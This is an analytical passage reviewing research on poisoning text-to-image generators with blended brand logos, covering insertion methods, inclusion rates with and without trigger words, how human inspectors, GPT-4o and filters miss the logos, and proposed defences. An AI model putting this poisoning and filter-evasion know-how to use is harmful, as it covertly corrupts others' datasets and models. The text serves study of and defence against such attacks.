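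PSNR also gives a rough idea of how big the logos were. If a pasted logo typically differs from whatever it covers by 100 levels out of 255, a PSNR of 20.59 means that it takes up nearly 6% of the picture, equivalent to a square about a quarter as wide as the image. The 100 levels are a guess, and a logo with more contrast would be smaller. But unless the contrast was extreme, the pasted logos were not tiny. The blended logos were of similar size, so they must be hard to notice in large part because they match the scene.

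LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, is meant to be closer to human judgement. It passes both pictures through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses, so a slight shift in brightness counts for less than a new shape. Two identical pictures score 0. Shan and colleagues limited Nightshade's supposedly invisible changes to an LPIPS of 0.07. A blended logo scores somewhat higher, at 0.095, as one would expect of a change people can see.

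CLIP image similarity compares what the two pictures show. It is the cosine between the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for them, so a score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The blended pictures score 0.970 and the pasted ones 0.935. This is the least demanding of the three tests, for the reason Ruiz and colleagues give about the clocks. A cup with a face on it still fits the description "a cup", so CLIP should rate the two pictures as very similar however well the face is drawn. The last row of the table shows that the logo changes a picture's match with its caption very little.

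Blending therefore beats random pasting on every measure and on both datasets, but random pasting is easy to beat. Someone who added the logo to the cup by hand in photo-editing software and matched the greys would probably do much better than random pasting, and Jang and colleagues include no such comparison in these figures. All four measures also require the original picture, which someone who downloads the dataset doesn't have. That person can only judge whether the picture looks natural, so the researchers also had people and GPT-4o inspect the poisoned images.

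### Pictures that resist insertion

In smooth scenes such as snowfields, Jang and colleagues' program either fails to insert a logo or makes it far too noticeable. In pictures that contain writing, such as a tarot card with a title printed at the bottom, changes to the writing are obvious even when the logo blends in.

The researchers dropped the pictures on which the insertion kept failing. To find the visually complex ones they preferred, they drew 10,000 pictures at random, ranked them by entropy, and gave priority to those at the top. The usual form of this measure is

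$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of pixels with brightness $k$. A blank picture scores 0, and one that uses all 256 brightness levels equally scores 8. A snowfield would come near the bottom of such a ranking and a crowded café near the top.

The similarity scores for the Midjourney images therefore come from pictures that suited the method, and don't show how well it would do on an ordinary mix. The share of attempts that succeed is also unknown, because the researchers don't say how many pictures they dropped. The tarot scores are a useful check because the researchers started from the whole deck of 78 cards instead of picking the busiest images. Blending still did better, but by a smaller margin on most measures. However, tarot cards are full of figures, furniture and ornament, so they barely test the method on plain scenes.

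This selectiveness is only a minor problem for the attacker at low poisoning ratios. Someone who wants logos in a quarter of a dataset can choose the images where they blend in best and leave plain scenes such as snowfields unaltered. At a ratio of 100%, every image must contain a logo, so the attacker has to discard plain scenes where the logo doesn't blend in, which makes the dataset less varied.

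Better generators should reduce the number of failures. Jang and colleagues used SDXL to insert the logos because they had limited computing power, and they expect a more advanced model such as FLUX to produce more detailed logos that match the picture's style more closely. Even with a better model, a snowfield would probably need a new object, such as a sign or a sledge, for a logo to look natural there, and adding that object would change the picture much more than adding a logo to a cup does.

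## How often the logo appears in generated images, and how clearly

Jang and colleagues took their two test datasets from Hugging Face, where an attacker might well publish one. The Midjourney dataset contains about 1.2 million images, four for each of roughly 300,000 prompts, but the researchers used only 3,000 images because their computing power was limited. They fine-tuned SDXL with LoRA for 20 epochs on these images and for 50 epochs on the second dataset, 78 tarot cards, because a model needs more passes over such a small set to learn its style.

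The experiments used eight invented logos, which no viewer could know beforehand, and six real ones that SDXL couldn't already draw. The averages below cover only the invented logos. The logo inclusion rate is the share of a model's 100 test images in which the detection program found the logo. None of the test prompts had appeared in training or contained the word "logo".

### Results by poisoning ratio

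| Average over eight logos | Ratio of 25% | Ratio of 50% | Ratio of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo inclusion rate, Midjourney | 10.50% | 25.63% | 45.00% |
| Logo inclusion rate, tarot | 14.25% | 21.25% | 39.68% |
| First-attack epoch, Midjourney | 28.00 | 19.50 | 10.38 |
| First-attack epoch, tarot | 82.25 | 42.50 | 28.00 |

Each rate is based on 800 images, 100 for each of eight logos. The models trained on Midjourney images put the logo in 84 of the 800 when 25% of the training images were altered, and in 360 when all of them were. The rate rises with the share of altered images on both datasets, as expected from the training objective, but less steeply on the tarot cards, where quadrupling that share less than triples the rate.

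To see what this means for a user, suppose a generator returns four pictures for each prompt. If each picture contains the logo with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the four contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^4 .$$

At an inclusion rate of 10.5%, there is about a 36% chance that at least one of the first prompt's four pictures includes a logo, so most users would see no logo at that point. After five prompts, or 20 pictures, the chance is 89%. At an inclusion rate of 45%, it is about 91% after the first prompt.

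How readily a logo appears depends on the logo and the prompt, so sets of four images without one are more common than the formula suggests. In a separate experiment, Jang and colleagues report rates of 51%, 48%, 43% and 18% for four poisoned models. Applying the formula to the average rate of 40% gives an 87% chance of at least one logo in four images. Calculating the chance for each model and then averaging gives 83%.

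The researchers publish the averages in the table without error bars, but the spread among those four models also gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. The four models' results have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If results for the eight invented logos vary as much, an average over eight has a standard error of about 5 points, so another eight logos could easily have given 40% or 50% instead of 45%. The four models may have differed in more than their logos, in which case this estimate overstates the uncertainty. The upward trend is more certain than any single average because the researchers used the same eight logos at every ratio.

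How often the logo appears also depends on the prompts. Those that Jang and colleagues list for the Midjourney test are often bizarre, such as a man skateboarding in a large bathroom or a clock tower on a phone. They cover many kinds of scene, as a test of a trigger-free attack should. But someone who mostly generates street scenes and clothing would probably get more logos than average, and someone who mostly generates landscapes would probably get fewer.

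The tarot prompts are a narrower test than they seem. All eight open with the phrase that calls up the tarot style, and several describe particular cards, such as the ace of swords and the page of pentacles, from the deck used to train the model. Most of the scenes were therefore already in the training data, although the wording was new. This may be why the tarot models learned the logo from so little material. At a ratio of 100%, 50 passes over 78 cards come to 3,900 pictures with the logo, compared with 60,000 for 20 passes over 3,000 Midjourney images, yet the rates are only about 5 points apart. The style phrase doesn't count as a trigger, because it accompanies the clean cards as well as the altered ones, and a user who trained a model on tarot cards would normally type it. But the published rates don't show whether the logo appears when the user leaves the phrase out.

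### Results on other generators

Jang and colleagues call their attack model-agnostic because a visible logo isn't tailored to any one model. To test this, they also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller relative of SDXL, and FLUX, which is newer and has a different architecture. The SDXL figures here are for a ratio of 100%.

| Average at a ratio of 100% | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | FLUX |
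|---|---|---|---|
| Logo inclusion rate, Midjourney | 27.63% | 45.00% | 23.88% |
| Logo inclusion rate, tarot | 44.88% | 39.68% | 33.88% |
| First-attack epoch, Midjourney | 12.13 | 10.38 | 11.00 |
| First-attack epoch, tarot | 37.13 | 28.00 | 76.75 |

The researchers warn against comparing these generators directly because they differ in architecture and resolution. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores well below SDXL on the Midjourney images but above it on the tarot cards, so the table doesn't show that one is more vulnerable than the other. Resolution might explain part of the Midjourney gap. Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally makes pictures 512 pixels wide and SDXL 1,024, so a logo that takes up a quarter of the width gets 128 pixels in one and 256 in the other, and a detector may fail to recognise the coarser version. But the resolutions differ in the same way for the tarot cards, where Stable Diffusion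 1.5 scores higher.

FLUX has the lowest rate on both datasets. The researchers say it also drew the logo most clearly and blended it most naturally into the scene, but they base this on example images and give no score. So a better generator doesn't necessarily produce the logo more often, though each appearance may be worth more to the advertiser. The table does show that the attack works to a substantial degree on three quite different generators when every training picture carries the logo. Jang and colleagues don't report results for FLUX or Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the lower ratios that a cautious attacker would prefer.

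### Whether the logo is recognisable

The inclusion rate depends on the accuracy of the program that detects the logos, which is also used to check the altered training pictures. Jang and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.5 for counting logos in generated images, but the default in their outline of the insertion program is 0.4. Some logos in the training pictures may therefore fall below the counting threshold, so even perfect copies of them would not be counted. The last retouching step probably lifts many of them over the higher threshold. Running the detector at 0.5 on the training pictures would show how many, and what the highest achievable inclusion rate is.

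GPT-4o and the human judges each confirmed 85% of the program's detections. But each judge had a reference picture of the logo, so the test shows that someone looking for the logo can see the resemblance. Invented logos can't be used to test whether a person scrolling past would recognise the brand, because nobody already knows them. Jang and colleagues also give no figures for the size of the logos in the generated images or for how many are misshapen.

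Since nobody measured how many logos the program misses, the true rate could be lower or higher than the measured one:

$$\text{true rate}=\text{measured rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, here 85% if the judges were right. Recall is the share of real logos that the program finds. If recall is also 85%, the false detections and missed logos cancel out, and the measured 45% is correct. The true rate is 38% if the program finds every logo and 76% if it finds only half of them.

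Jang and colleagues trained models on the clean datasets to compare image quality, but they also leave out a simple control, the logo inclusion rate for these models. An unpoisoned model should never draw a newly invented logo, but the detector can still report one, for example when a yellow plate resembles a yellow face. The 85% agreement leaves room for quite a few such errors. If 15% of the detections at the 45% rate are false, the detector found a non-existent logo in nearly 7 of every 100 images, or in about 11% of the images without one. If it made that error equally often on a clean model's images, the clean model would score about 11%. The lowest Midjourney figure, 10.5% at a ratio of 25%, would then be no evidence of an effect.

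The first-attack epochs make it unlikely that the detector raises false alarms in 11% of images. At a ratio of 25%, it found nothing on the backpack until epoch 28 on average, after examining 108 images for a typical logo. With an 11% false-alarm rate, it would usually have reported a logo within about three epochs, so false alarms must be much rarer, at least in pictures of backpacks. This evidence would be weaker if the researchers reused the same starting noise at every epoch, since the images would then be variations on only four pictures. Most of the detections that the judges rejected were probably failed attempts at the logo, which a clean model wouldn't make. The rate for a clean model is therefore probably close to zero, but the researchers could have measured it with only 100 more images per logo.

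### Why the first-attack epoch is a noisy measure

The first-appearance epochs and the inclusion rates appear to conflict. At a ratio of 25%, the logo first appears at epoch 28 on average, yet the researchers found it in 10.5% of images at epoch 20. The gap is larger for the tarot images, whose inclusion rates come from epoch 50, although at a ratio of 25% the logo first appears at epoch 82. For FLUX, the detector found the logo in about a third of the tarot images at epoch 50. At that rate, a set of four images would include at least one logo 81% of the time, but the average first appearance is at epoch 77.

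The inclusion rate averages over many scenes, but Jang and colleagues measured the first-attack epoch on a single prompt, which was the backpack for the Midjourney models and one of the test prompts for the tarot models. The tarot prompt evidently rarely produced the logo. With only four images per epoch, chance also strongly affects the first-attack epoch.

Averaging over eight logos adds to the problem, because one slow logo can raise the average a lot. For example, if seven logos appeared at epoch 20 and one at epoch 84, the average would be 28. A median would have been more informative. The researchers also don't say what they recorded if a logo never appeared on the test prompt.

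The measure is still useful for comparing ratios because the prompt and the logos stay the same. On both datasets, the logo appears sooner when more of the pictures contain it. The attacker's success also depends on the length of training, which the attacker can't control. A user who downloaded a dataset with a 25% ratio and stopped training after ten epochs might end up with a model that hardly ever draws the logo.

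### Whether the images are otherwise as good

Jang and colleagues used CLIP scores to compare how well pictures matched their prompts after fine-tuning on the Midjourney images. The model trained on clean images scored 0.314 and the one trained on poisoned images scored 0.313. For the tarot cards, similarity to the deck's style was 0.880 with the clean model and 0.872 with the poisoned one. They also generated pairs of pictures from the clean and poisoned models with the same starting noise, and report minimal differences apart from the logo.

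These results support the claim that poisoning leaves the model fit for its purpose. The CLIP score falls by about 0.3% and the style score by about 0.9%, and the researchers report no measure of random variation, so even these small drops may be due to chance. However, the CLIP score is not a very demanding test, because a small logo hardly changes how well an image matches its prompt, and most of the poisoned model's images have no detected logo. For general image quality, the researchers provide paired examples but no score.

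The scores matter mainly because people use them to judge whether training went well. A user who compared the two models on prompt matching would have no reason to prefer the clean one. The user would notice the logo immediately in the paired pictures, but someone with only the poisoned dataset can't train the clean model needed to make the pairs.

### When a second model learns from the first one's images

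People share generated images, and others train models on them. If the logo carries over to these new models, Jang and colleagues call it secondary model poisoning. They tested for this by training second models on images generated by poisoned ones. No attacker takes part in this step, and none of the prompts used to generate the images contained the word "logo".

The second model still produced the logo in all four trials. In three of them, the inclusion rate fell from 51% to 43%, from 48% to 41%, and from 43% to 35% between the first and second models, so the second model kept 81% to 85% of the first one's rate. In the fourth trial, the rate fell from 18% to 7%, or 39% of the first model's rate.

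The researchers conclude that a logo persists better when the first model generates it more often. That conclusion depends entirely on the trial that started at 18%. If each figure comes from 100 images, as in the main experiment, the share retained in that trial could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 89%, so it might be the same as in the other three. The conclusion may well be right, but four trials aren't enough to establish it.

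The logo faded surprisingly little when it started from a high rate. In the main experiment, training on a set in which half the images had the logo gave an average rate of 25.6%. Training a second model on the first model's images, about half of which the detector flagged, gave more than 40%. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of other logos, which could be enough given how much results vary between logos. There are at least two other possible reasons. The detector may have missed some logos in the first model's images, so that the second model's training set contained more of them than the measured rate indicates. A logo that one generator has already drawn may also be easier for another to learn than one inserted by editing, because it has the shapes and positions that generators tend to produce. Measuring how often each logo appears after both kinds of training would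 show whether the choice of logos explains the difference.

The researchers tested only one round, in which all the training images came from the poisoned model. If each new model kept 84% of the previous one's rate, a logo that started in 51% of images would still appear in about a quarter of them after four rounds. On the open web, though, the poisoned model's images would be mixed with many others. If a tenth of a training set came from a model that draws the logo half the time, only 5% of the set would contain the logo, a fifth of the lowest ratio that Jang and colleagues tried without a trigger. The experiment therefore shows a risk for people who build a training set from one model's output, a common way to imitate a model, but it doesn't show that a logo would spread through the web unaided.

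Work on other kinds of poisoning also finds that planted patterns can pass from one model to the next. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes an attack in which a poisoned diffusion model generates training pictures for an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The generated pictures of one category contain the attacker's pattern, and the classifier learns it as a backdoor. Pan and colleagues, however, suggest that training a classifier on a poisoned generator's images could sometimes be safer than training it on the original poisoned data. When the poisoning ratio is low, the generator mostly puts the planted patch on pictures that match their captions, so the patch survives but most of the wrong labels that would have misled the classifier disappear. This would not protect against logo poisoning, because an advertiser only needs the logo to survive.

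### Replications, newer generators and video

A limited search found only one independent run of the attack. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline on a version of FLUX. They got a low logo rate, above zero only for Apple and McDonald's, but their setup was built for nearly invisible logos, so this was not a like-for-like replication. All the inclusion rates for clearly visible, trigger-free logos therefore come from one research group. There is also little sign that others are building on the method. In July 2026, the Hugging Face page for the paper by Jang and colleagues listed two datasets that cite it and no models, although uploaders often don't cite the papers they use.

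The search also found no test on an image generator newer than FLUX, which was released in 2024. The basic mechanism should work on any model that learns from its training pictures, but the rates for the three generators tested so far differ so much that the rate for another is hard to predict.

For video, the closest evidence concerns brands that a service adds on purpose. *BrandFusion* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that video services earn money by adding advertisers' brands to users' requests. Its system rewrites the prompt so that, for instance, a woman walking her dog in a park passes a parked BMW. In tests of 18 well-known brands on three commercial video generators, the brand appeared in 88% to 95% of the videos. Just adding the brand's name to the end of the prompt produced it in 64% to 72%. These rates aren't comparable with those for poisoned image generators, but they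 give context for a rate of 45%, since a generator can leave out even a famous brand that the prompt names.

For brands that a video generator doesn't know, the researchers train a LoRA add-on that responds to a trigger word, usually the brand's name. The technique resembles poisoning, but the service provider uses it knowingly and controls the prompt. *BadVideo* presents a covert attack on video generators that hides content in background objects and other details the prompt leaves open. Jang and colleagues' logos also appear in such details, but *BadVideo* is a backdoor attack, which needs a trigger. The search found no attempt to make a video generator add a logo without one. Such a logo would have to keep its shape from frame to frame as the object under it moved, and experiments on still images don't test that.

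## Whether inspectors and filters notice the poisoned images

People who download a dataset may look through the images before training a model on them. To test what they would notice, Jang and colleagues showed each participant 50 images one at a time, a mix of 25 originals and 25 poisoned images that all contained the same logo. The researchers warned participants that an attacker might have manipulated some of the images, and asked them to accept or reject each one for training based on its quality, its match with the caption and any sign of manipulation. Participants who rejected an image had to choose a reason from a list. The researchers repeated the procedure with pasted logos, and gave GPT-4o the same questions.

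### What people and GPT-4o rejected

The published rejection rate counts only images that someone marked as manipulated. People rejected between 0.52% and 1.50% of the blended and original images in each group, across both the Midjourney and tarot datasets. They easily spotted the pasted logos, but the researchers show those rates only in a bar chart without numbers. GPT-4o rejected 6.2% of the blended images, slightly more than people did, which Jang and colleagues describe as close to its rate for original images.

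The rate for original images matters because an inspector who rejects pictures at random will also reject some poisoned ones. Suppose a share $r$ of the pictures is poisoned, and the inspector flags a share $h$ of the poisoned pictures and a share $f$ of the clean ones. The chance that a flagged picture is poisoned is

$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{rh}{rh+(1-r)f}.$$

If $h$ and $f$ are equal, this is just $r$, so a flag gives no information. GPT-4o flags clean pictures about as often as poisoned ones, so removing the pictures it flags would hardly change the poisoning ratio. Even if it never flagged a clean picture, removing the 6.2% of poisoned pictures it flags would only lower a 25% ratio to 23.8%.

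The study made detection easier than it would normally be, because participants expected manipulation and half of the images they saw had the same logo. Yet on average they flagged at most 1.5% of the 25 poisoned images each of them saw, so at least five in eight participants flagged none. They were evidently paying attention, because they caught the pasted logos.

The published rate does not count anyone who rejected an image because of a smeared detail and gave poor quality as the reason. Participants may also have noticed the logo and thought nothing of it, since real mugs and backpacks often have logos. The study therefore shows that people rarely take a blended logo for tampering, but this does not mean they fail to see it. Asking participants afterwards whether they had noticed a recurring mark would have distinguished the two.

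Jang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the logo harder to notice by limiting its size, leaving any writing in the picture unchanged, and using a depth-estimation program to place the logo in the background, where people look less. They show examples of some of these options but don't measure how much they help. A small logo in the background is also worth less to an advertiser if the trained model learns to draw it that way.

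### Why filters that judge one image at a time fail

People who assemble large datasets often use CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption, then discard pictures with low scores. This does little against a planted logo, because blending one in hardly changes the score. The logo could make a picture fail only if its score was already close to the cut-off, and an attacker can avoid this by choosing pictures with high scores. Even random pasting changes the score very little, so a CLIP filter would probably miss most of the pasted logos that people spotted easily.

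A more elaborate filter, ConceptLens, comes from Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?* It uses an existing model trained on 14.1 million images with text to take several measurements of each picture and its caption. These include how well the picture as a whole matches the text, how confidently the model can use the picture to fill in a missing word of the caption, and which parts of the picture it associates with each word. The program then calculates how unusual the measurements $x$ are:

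$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the measurements for clean pictures, and $\Sigma$ describes how much those measurements vary and how they vary together. $D$ is the distance from a typical clean picture, relative to the normal variation. The program flags pictures whose $D$ is too large. It needs clean examples to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but no examples of an attack.

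Chang and colleagues compared ConceptLens with three simpler filters on 500 pictures of dogs. The attacks were Nightshade, which alters a picture's pixels, and Object-Backdoor, which adds a trigger to the caption and changes "dog" to "cat".

| Filter | Nightshade pictures caught | Object-Backdoor pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between picture and caption | 89.4% | 77.2% | 19% |
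| Similarity to a picture generated from the caption | 100% | 26% | 16% |
| Unusually high training loss | 16% | 18% | 11% |
| ConceptLens | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |

In a clean dataset of 3,000 pictures, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would wrongly flag 12 pictures, compared with 570 at 19%. The training-loss filter is barely better than chance. ConceptLens did extremely well, but it checks for conflicts between a picture and its caption, and both attacks create such a conflict, at least as a model processes them.

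Brand insertion doesn't create such a conflict. Chang and colleagues give the example of a picture that shows a Coca-Cola logo and is accurately captioned "a bottle of cola". They say ConceptLens can't filter it out because the shift in meaning is too weak. Yet their experiment with Pepsi showed that pictures like this can teach a model to favour a brand. A backpack with an unknown logo, captioned "a backpack", would be just as hard to filter.

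Comparing the average of many pictures with the average of a clean dataset could reveal a logo that checking each picture separately would miss. Suppose the logo shifts one of the measurements by a tenth of its normal spread. A single picture shifted that far looks ordinary. But the random error in an average of 2,500 pictures is only a fiftieth of the spread, so the same shift in the average is five times the error and very unlikely to be chance. Unlike a search for the repeated logo itself, this test requires the clean dataset to be trustworthy and have the same mix of scenes, and someone downloading a stranger's pictures rarely has one like that.

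### Comparing many images at once

Jang and colleagues argue that only a set-based check, which compares many images to find a repeated element, can stop their attack. They first tested this by showing GPT-4o the images one after another in a single long conversation, with the earlier images and answers kept in the input. Once GPT-4o had flagged an unnatural logo in one image, it output "Same Logo!" for later ones. They also tested it by joining four images into one and asking about them together. This often exposed the logo, but GPT-4o still classified some of the poisoned images as natural.

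The evidence is a few examples, with no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters here for the same reason as in the inspection study. A model that has to look for repeated elements may flag ones that belong in the pictures, such as the pentacles in a tarot deck. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and a newer one might well do better.

The long conversation works only after GPT-4o has flagged a poisoned image. If it flags 6.2% of poisoned images without an earlier hit to go on, and each attempt is independent, it has about a 50% chance of a first hit within 11 poisoned images and an 80% chance within 25. It will sometimes flag a clean image before then, but the detail that caused the false alarm is unlikely to recur in other images, so a second sighting of the same mark is much stronger evidence of poisoning than the first.

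Jang and colleagues did not pursue set-based checks further because long inputs make GPT-4o expensive to run. That cost is a serious obstacle to cleaning a large dataset, but much less of an obstacle to checking whether it needs cleaning. If a quarter of the pictures contain the logo, a random sample of 20 has a 98% chance of including at least two of them, and a person could compare the 20 pictures side by side without an AI model. A higher ratio of poisoned images makes the attack work better but also makes it easier to detect this way. Sampling fails when the logo is rare. At a ratio of 1%, which could be enough for a logo linked to a particular word, the chance of getting at least two in a sample of 20 is below 2%.

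### A cheaper search for repeated marks

An ordinary program could search the whole dataset without a large language model. It would crop everything that might be a logo from each picture, convert each crop into a list of numbers, group similar crops from different pictures, and count how many pictures each group covers. Jang and colleagues' insertion program already contains the main parts, since it uses OWLv2 to find possible logos and DINOv2 to compare them. Unlike the attacker, a defender has no reference pictures of the logo, but can compare the crops with each other. For a crop $a$, the count would be

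$$c(a)=\text{number of other pictures containing a crop } b \text{ with } \cos\big(f(a),f(b)\big)>\tau,$$

where $f$ converts a crop into numbers and $\tau$ is the similarity threshold. With ten crops from each of 3,000 pictures, there are about 450 million pairs to compare, which is a small job for a modern graphics card. Inserting the logos takes far longer. Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, ran Jang and colleagues' insertion method on pictures of Pokémon and needed 273 seconds of graphics-card time per picture. At that speed, poisoning 750 pictures would take one card 57 hours.

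The program wouldn't have to find every copy of the logo. Suppose 750 of 3,000 pictures contain the logo (a 25% ratio), the program misses half of them, and 1% of unrelated pictures happen to contain a crop similar enough to count as a match. An ordinary crop would then match about 30 pictures and the logo about 400, so the logo would stand out. With a 1% ratio, only 30 pictures would contain the logo, and the program couldn't distinguish them from the accidental matches.

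Finding the crops could be the weakest step. OWLv2 misses fewer logos when the user lowers its threshold, but it then returns many more boxes that don't contain logos. *SLANT* (2024), a study of how logos mislead image-recognition models, suggests another way to sort the boxes. It used CLIP to score the pictures in a web dataset by how well they matched descriptions of logos, and kept the top 1%, about 87,000 pictures. In a check of 200, about 2% were not what the researchers wanted. But the logo fills the whole frame in those pictures, so to be useful here the scoring would have to work equally well on small, sometimes blurry crops. The 2% figure also doesn't measure how many logos the method missed.

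A high count doesn't prove that anyone planted the mark, because a famous logo, a photo agency's watermark or an artist's signature can also recur throughout a dataset. One clue is where the mark appears. Apple's logo normally appears on laptops and phones, whereas Jang and colleagues' program puts a logo wherever it fits, so the same mark may turn up on a cup, a chair and a sign. Another clue is how common the mark is in other collections of similar pictures. A new company's logo should be almost absent from those collections, while a well-known brand's logo should be about as common there as in the dataset, so a large excess in the dataset would be suspicious.

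If the pictures come from a public source, comparing them with the originals would be more conclusive. The Midjourney and tarot datasets are both public, so anyone who made this comparison would find the largest changes around the logo. An attacker can prevent this by using new pictures that nobody else has. The attacker could also make the logo look more natural by placing it on only one kind of product, but the trained model would then tend to draw it only on that product.

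Someone who just wants a model that draws no logos doesn't need to know who put them in the training pictures. They can delete every picture that contains the repeated mark, although this also removes some that weren't poisoned. If every picture contains the mark, they could use inpainting to remove it instead, but that might leave a repeated smudge for the model to learn.

An attacker could respond by varying the logo's colour and shape until the crops no longer matched. But this would also make the logo harder for a model to learn and for a viewer to recognise, which limits how much the attacker can vary it. A smaller logo might avoid detection in the first step, if the program that looks for logos misses it.

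Finding planted logos by grouping and counting crops is still a proposal. A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no published program that does it. The closest recent check of a whole dataset, *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), did not involve logos. It used a model called ImageBind to convert whole pictures into lists of numbers, then plotted the lists for a normal and a poisoned dataset on a two-dimensional map. The researchers conclude that the model separates the two clearly. They report Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure the difference between two probability distributions, of 3.12 for 26,000 samples and 0.71 for 500. In this kind of map, however, the divergence measures how much the flattening to two dimensions distorts the relations between neighbouring points, not how far apart the datasets are, so the evidence for separation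 comes from the appearance of the maps.

A list of numbers representing a whole picture is also poorly suited to finding a small logo, because the logo barely changes the list. A picture of a café and one of a harbour that share only a logo would still have very different lists, so it is essential to crop the pictures before comparing them.

### Checking what a trained model draws

A user who has only the finished model, or who didn't check the training pictures, can still screen the images it generates with a program that recognises brands and blocks images containing them. Chang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's generator DALL-E 3 has such a safeguard, because it drew no Apple logos on laptops in their tests while nearly all the other generators drew some. But these programs can only detect logos they were built to recognise. Chang and colleagues point out that a new brand's planted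 logo would probably get past both the filter on the training data and the recogniser on the output. Rewriting prompts to keep out known brands has the same weakness.

The user doesn't need to know the logo to notice that the same mark keeps turning up in images that have nothing to do with each other. If each image contains the logo with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of $n$ images contain it is

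$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

At Jang and colleagues' lowest Midjourney rate, 10.5%, the chance that the logo appears at least twice is 64% in 20 images and 93% in 40. At 45%, two appearances in 20 images are almost certain. Someone still has to notice the repetition. People in the inspection study didn't flag the repeated logo, but they were judging images one by one. It is easier to spot a shared mark when 40 images are laid out in a grid, and the crop-and-count program could also look for one.

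Checking a model's images has some advantages over checking the dataset. The user can generate as many images as they like, and can prompt for unrelated scenes so that no brand has a good reason to appear in all of them. Prompts with mugs, signs and bags would give the logo plenty of places to appear. The user can also run the same prompts on the model from before fine-tuning. If the logo appears only in the fine-tuned model's images, it almost certainly came from the fine-tuning data or from an add-on. The main disadvantage is that someone who starts with a dataset has to train a model before running the test. The test also misses a logo linked to a particular word unless one of the prompts contains that word.

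Ho and colleagues provide some evidence that checking many outputs reveals more than checking one. They studied how the owner of a picture collection can mark it before publication and later show that someone trained a model on it. As a comparison, they used Jang and colleagues' method to insert a logo as the mark, then fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on the marked pictures. This was another independent run of the method, but it doesn't show how often a visible logo appeared. They trained a program to tell marked pictures from their originals and applied it to the models' output. It flagged only 12.8% of images from models trained on the marked pictures, at a threshold where it flagged at most 1% of images from clean models.

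They then compared the verifier's scores for 30 images from a suspect model with its scores for images from clean models. The test they used, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the score at which the two distributions differ most. If that gap is $D$ and there are many clean images to compare with, the probability of such a large gap arising by chance is roughly

$$e^{-2nD^2},\qquad n=30.$$

A gap of 44 percentage points is enough to bring this below 1 in 100,000. At that cut-off, the test detected 73.8% of the models trained on marked pictures. At a cut-off of $10^{-15}$, which requires a gap of about 76 points, it detected only 2.7%. A user deciding whether to keep a model would accept much weaker evidence than either, so the detection rate at a sensible cut-off would probably be higher than 73.8%. But Ho and colleagues had the original pictures and could train the verifier on the difference,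 which a user looking for an unknown logo can't do. The result therefore supports pooling many images, but doesn't show how well a user's own search would work.

Because the attack uses no trigger, it evades backdoor detectors that try to reconstruct one, as well as prompt scanners, which look for a word with an unusually large effect on the image. Comparing outputs with and without a suspected trigger also fails, because the logo is about equally likely to appear in both.

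Replacing the captions is another common way to break a trigger. Ho and colleagues had an AI model write new captions before training, and tested this against EnTruth, an auditing method that adds special pictures with a trigger word in their captions. On the older Stable Diffusion model, the detection rate for single images fell from 85.3% to 19.4%. A trigger-free logo has no trigger word to remove, but new captions that mention the logo would tie it to prompts that ask for one. This defense would work only if the captioning model describes small details, like the face on a café cup, in most of the poisoned pictures.

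Poisoned training images are easier to find and remove once a user has spotted a suspicious mark in the generated images. A few crops of the mark can serve as the reference pictures that Jang and colleagues' detector needs. The user can then search the training set for the mark, remove the pictures that contain it and train again from the original model.

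## Related experiments: brands tied to ordinary words, and faint logos that editing tools bring out

An attacker who links the logo to a word needs far fewer altered pictures, and the word can be one that people type anyway. Jang and colleagues tested this in two ways on the Midjourney images. In one test, they added the phrase "4K, high quality" only to the captions of pictures with the logo. Many people put phrases like this in their prompts, hoping for a better picture. In the other, they left the captions unchanged and inserted the logo only into pictures whose captions mentioned a backpack.

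| Poisoning ratio | Logo inclusion rate, "4K, high quality" | Logo inclusion rate, "backpack" | First-attack epoch, "4K, high quality" | First-attack epoch, "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 8.5% | 14.5 | 12.0 |
| 5% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 51.5% | 61.0% | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 65.0% | 78.5% | 5.0 | 3.5 |

At a ratio of 5%, nearly half of the images contained the logo. The trigger-free attack reached that rate only when every training picture had the logo. At 25%, the only ratio used in both experiments, the phrase produced the logo in 65.0% of images, compared with 10.5% for the trigger-free attack.

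This difference fits the prediction from the training objective, because clean pictures have little effect on what the model draws for a phrase that appears only in the captions of altered ones. The best phrase for an attacker is therefore rare in the training captions and common in people's prompts. If 5% of the dataset were poisoned and 5% of the clean captions also contained "4K, high quality", only about half of the pictures with that phrase would have the logo.

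A backpack is also a natural place for a logo, so some of the backpack test's higher rate may come from the scene rather than the word.

The phrase test also helps explain why a model trained only on pictures with the logo drew it in just 45% of images. With the phrase, a model trained on a quarter as many logo pictures reached 65%. If the test prompts were otherwise similar, unsuitable scenes and missed detections can't explain the whole shortfall, since they would have lowered both models' rates. Classifier-free guidance could explain why the phrase did better, since it should boost a logo linked to a word but not a trigger-free one.

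### From "cola" to Pepsi

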